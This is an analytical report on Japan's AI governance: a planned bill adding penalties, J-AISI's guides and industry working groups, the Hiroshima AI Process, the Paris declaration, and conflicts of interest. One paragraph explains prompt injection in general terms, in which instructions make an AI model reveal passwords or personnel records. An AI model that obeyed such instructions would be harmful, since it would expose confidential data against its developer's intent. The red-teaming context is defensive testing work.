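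On 11 November officials proposed hard law for specified risks from AI above a certain capability level. Existing laws and guidelines would cover less capable AI and other risks. Companies that provide the most capable AI would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could recommend action and then issue orders backed by penalties. Another draft a week later named misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. It limited penalties to companies that failed to report or obey orders, and it applied to foreign companies too, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

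On 27 November the government presented the outline of a bill to strengthen its powers and introduce penalties. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government still has to finalise the bill and submit it to parliament, so the Act has no penalties for now.

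The panels had left room for this in their 2025 report, which said that the government should consider new rules if existing ones could not handle new risks. At their final meeting, an unnamed member said that innovation and regulation did not have to conflict, but that if they did, the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. Murakami's 2024 argument does not adequately address this point for the most dangerous uses of AI, because people could die if one developer ignores a voluntary guideline, which is a greater harm than the sales a company may lose to slow or clumsy rules.

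Her warning about inflexible law still applies to the design of the bill. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and other states use 10²⁶ to define frontier models. A member of the working group expected that dangerous models would come to need less computing power and fall below such a threshold, and wanted to measure capabilities as well. Parliament could put the duty in the law and let the government update the technical threshold. That would keep much of the flexibility Murakami wants, but it would require reliable tests of what models can do, and J-AISI is only starting to build the ability to test them.

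A law would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Preferred Networks had told the study group in 2024 that foreign companies were unlikely to give Japan security-related information even if the law required it. Members of the 2026 working group warned that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would mainly burden domestic companies. They also feared that companies unsure whether the rules covered them would hold back. This is close to Murakami's original point about fear and clear limits.

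The minutes of an April 2026 meeting list Murakami as a member of the expert panel to which the working group belongs, but she is not one of the group's seven members. Her preference for guidelines dates from more than two years before the bill, so it cannot be taken as her opinion of the bill. The proposal would leave most companies that use AI, including insurers like hers, under the mix of guidelines and existing law that she favours.

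## Cooperation with companies and the Hiroshima AI Process

Murakami wants companies to share information with the government and with one another. At the Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024, she described knowledge of other countries' rules as an area where companies need not compete. She considered technology a competitive area and saw no need for companies to give away its substance.

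Murakami proposed that companies working abroad tell the Japanese government what they had learned about each country's rules, and that the government pass this on to all companies. She said the rules were changing so fast that it was a waste for every company to track them alone. For example, if 20 exporters each follow the AI rules of ten countries, they do 200 pieces of research when ten might be enough.

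At the same roundtable, Yutaka Matsuo gave an example of a question such an exchange could settle. People around him were discussing whether Singapore's copyright law applied to AI training on a cloud server in Singapore. He thought there was almost no real risk, but the possibility made things harder for the manager in charge. One company's legal answer could help other companies without revealing how its model works.

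Murakami thought Japanese companies were very bad at this kind of cooperation. At IBM she had been surprised that American companies exchanged information with rivals in non-competitive areas and appealed to the government together, while Japanese companies were often reluctant to share even there. This is one person's experience, and she gave no figures. When the moderator asked for closing thoughts on what was important, she chose cooperation in non-competitive areas.

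The line between the two areas is less clear than she suggested. A company that has worked out how a foreign regulator treats its product loses its head start if it shares what it knows with rivals. Safety failures are even harder to share. Everyone benefits from hearing how an AI system leaked customer data, but the company that reports the leak may lose customers. The government could help by removing the company's name before passing the information on.

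### What J-AISI has built with companies

J-AISI set up a working group with businesses in March 2025. By March 2026 the group had more than 30 participating organisations and four subgroups, according to J-AISI's status report. Two subgroups cover healthcare and robotics. The other two work on problems that many industries share: data quality and conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

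According to Murakami's June 2025 slides, the subgroups would produce test scenarios, guides, datasets and tools for their fields, and J-AISI would use the results to improve its general guides. Her chart also included a subgroup for start-ups, which is not among the four in the status report. J-AISI argues in its July 2026 deck for relying on industry experts because society will accept AI more readily if experts in a field present the guidelines and test results. This reasoning resembles Murakami's own case for safety.

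The institute's two main guides are for companies that develop or provide AI systems. One covers what to evaluate, and J-AISI revised it in March 2025 to add test items for multimodal AI, which handles images or sound as well as text. The other covers red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. J-AISI tried the method on a prototype and added the detailed procedures and reports to the guide.

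A red team might try prompt injection, which Murakami described in her slides. In this attack, a user gives an AI system instructions that make it behave in a way its developer did not intend, such as revealing passwords or personnel records. Testers would try many such instructions on a company's own assistant and record which ones worked. The company would then fix the weaknesses and test again.

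Companies found it hard to turn the guides into tests because this took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. J-AISI therefore released its evaluation tool in September 2025, with test data and source code that anyone can use or adapt. The next month it formed a task force of about ten companies with AI businesses, which compared the tool with the problems they faced in practice. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the results in February 2026. The discussions were to lead to specific proposals for improvement from fiscal 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the companies' input has improved the tool.

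The J-AISI work that comes closest to the exchange Murakami proposed is its "crosswalk", which compares Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both documents are voluntary. A company that already follows the NIST framework can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the Japanese guidelines it has covered and which remain. Murakami noted that other countries' guidelines could also be compared using the NIST framework as a common reference.

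This is useful but much narrower than her proposal. Both documents are voluntary guidance, but the companies she had in mind also need to know about binding law and how regulators apply it. The information also does not always reach companies. For example, J-AISI and an American research firm studied how US organisations, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity, and J-AISI shared the results at a study session for ministries and agencies. Murakami had wanted the government to pass such knowledge on to every company.

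### The conformity assessment subgroup

The subgroup on conformity assessment has taken on a problem that the government partly created through its regulatory reforms. Since 2021 Japan has been removing rules that required people to carry out checks in person, such as visual inspections. It had revised 7,983 of 8,162 such rules by the end of May 2025, according to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report from the American think tank CSIS. AI can now do some of this work, but the reforms did not specify which systems are good enough or who is liable when one fails. CSIS expects companies to find it hard to use AI for these checks until the government settles both points.

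J-AISI and the subgroup formed a committee of experts from certification bodies and standards organisations. The committee reviewed existing ways of certifying products and considered how they might work for AI. It used human-machine teaming as its test case. J-AISI also discussed joint certification and related standards with European standards experts, Germany's accreditation body and Microsoft, among others.

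By March 2026 this had produced research on how certification might work, but J-AISI had not announced a certificate companies could apply for. A factory that wants to replace a human inspector with AI still has no official way to show that its system is good enough. That is understandable after one year, especially as ISO/IEC 42007, the international standard for assessing AI systems, is still in development.

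### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, just as generative AI became a major political issue, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 agreed to it in May and completed a policy framework in December. Chizuru Suga of the economy ministry said at the 2024 roundtable that chairing the talks had given Japan an overview of the regulatory approaches other countries were trying. The government had thus gained the kind of knowledge that Murakami wanted companies to share.

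The framework includes guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, including by red teaming. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate. Where technically feasible, they should use watermarks or similar methods so people can recognise AI-generated content.

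The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024, is a voluntary group of countries that support the process, including some outside the G7. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first reports appeared in April 2025, and 19 companies were taking part by 26 May, according to Murakami's slides. The scheme does not include an independent audit.

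Murakami presents J-AISI as a result of this history. In her 2025 slides, Japan founded the institute after the discussions in the Hiroshima process and the AI Safety Summit in Britain. J-AISI's 2026 deck mentions only the Hiroshima process in the same place. Murakami's version is more complete, since the British summit also came before the institute. But J-AISI and the process have different jobs:

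| | Hiroshima AI Process | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Type | International initiative of the G7 | Japanese government body |
| Main task | Agree on principles and a code for advanced AI | Study and promote ways of evaluating AI safety |
| Role of companies | Follow the code and report on it | Join working groups and use the guides |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct was finished before J-AISI opened, and some of the institute's work has little to do with the process. On 26 October 2026, for example, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to draw on J-AISI's expertise when using high-performance AI to look for weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

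### Common standards for firms abroad

Murakami also bases her argument for common standards on the cost of keeping up with each country's rules. In her 2025 slides, she argued that Japan could help make national policies consistent by publishing comparisons of guidelines and taking an active part in international meetings.

Suppose a Japanese company sells the same AI system in three countries that each have their own guidance on red teaming. The company has to do the work three times if the countries want different tests and records, but it can reuse most of its work if they accept the same methods. This saves money whether the rules are voluntary or binding, so it supports common standards more than soft law.

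J-AISI's part in this is mostly technical. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. Its members test AI models together and compare methods. In one joint exercise, they studied how to evaluate models in different languages. This matters for Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might not refuse it in Japanese.

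The institute also works directly with foreign developers and Japanese security firms. In October 2025 Murakami signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. In January 2026 J-AISI brought private Japanese security companies to a red-teaming challenge in Singapore. The same month, J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, where J-AISI presented its working group's activities. This is close to what Murakami promised in 2024, when she said J-AISI would pass overseas developments on to Japanese businesses.

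### Japan at the Paris meeting

International talks in autumn 2026 focused on the most capable models. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and issued a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that setting up a high-level expert group was among the options.

On 9 November Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online. She said that cutting-edge AI brought new security problems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with them together. She also wanted more international discussion of how to promote innovation while managing risk. Japan aimed to host an AI summit soon, she said (Jiji Press, 2026, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*).

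The meeting produced a voluntary declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which credits the Hiroshima process and other efforts with laying the groundwork for cooperation. Sources disagree on whether Japan signed it. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including Japan. Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists six countries without Japan, but notes that the declaration is open to new endorsements. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same six, and *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. Japan may have joined late, or the Dutch list may be wrong.

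In an argument much like Murakami's, the declaration calls for independent third-party evaluation to build trust and enable wider adoption of AI. It also calls for strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This goes further than asking companies to describe their own practices. But the declaration is voluntary, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

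### What companies leave out

Reports that companies write about themselves can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might test a model for ten kinds of misuse, find serious problems with two and describe only its work on the other eight. Such reports can show that a company has a process for managing risk, and other companies can learn from them, but a reader cannot tell from them alone whether the process works.

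J-AISI cannot demand the missing results. CSIS suggests the government could use the reporting framework when it investigates advanced models under the AI Promotion Act. Officials could then compare a company's published claims with its answers to their questions. This would make the reports more useful, though companies might write them less frankly if they expected investigators to read them. The reporting duty officials proposed in November 2026 would deal with part of the problem.

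### Independence from industry

Murakami directs J-AISI and is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, whose insurance business uses AI. Her two roles are relevant to how J-AISI should handle conflicts of interest, though they do not show that either job has influenced her decisions in the other. None of the four subgroups is specifically for insurance, but if J-AISI wrote a guide to AI in insurance, Murakami would oversee advice that applied to her other employer. A clear rule on when she should step aside would protect both her and the institute.

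The same issue arises with the companies in J-AISI's groups, which know where the guides are impractical but also benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Sharing knowledge and pursuing their own interests can overlap, as in Murakami's example of American rivals that shared information and also lobbied the government together. J-AISI therefore needs to make clear which companies asked for which changes, and to leave final decisions to people with no stake in the result.

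J-AISI's independence already has some protection. The other members of its Steering Committee come from ministries and public research institutes, ministries observe the working group, and outsiders can inspect the evaluation tool's code and test data. But independence will matter more if J-AISI starts evaluating companies' models itself, as it plans to, because a favourable result could then help a company sell its product. Confidentiality will matter more too, and J-AISI acknowledges in its status report that its member organisations have different information-management policies, which could make a developer reluctant to hand over an unreleased model.

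The best argument for working closely with companies is that J-AISI needs their expertise. It is short of staff, and it says that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make recruitment harder. Companies have the engineers, the systems and experience with failures. The British and American institutes also work with private companies on evaluations, so cooperation with industry need not prevent serious testing. An institute that avoided close work with industry might be more independent but know too little to write useful guides.

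Cooperation also brings more people into the discussion. Eleven IT industry groups have joined J-AISI's talks on AI security, so it can reach far more companies than it could consult one by one. But J-AISI says its working group's participants come mainly from the private sector. A hospital and a software company may agree on a test that misses what matters to patients, so the discussion also has to include the people AI systems affect.

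For companies that work abroad, the strongest defense of Japan's approach is its compatibility with foreign rules. CSIS found that the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, technical documentation and transparency, largely match the practices in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. A Japanese company that follows the guidelines has therefore done some of the preparation for the European market. It still has to comply with EU law, which can be enforced against a company that fails to follow a required process even if nobody has been harmed.
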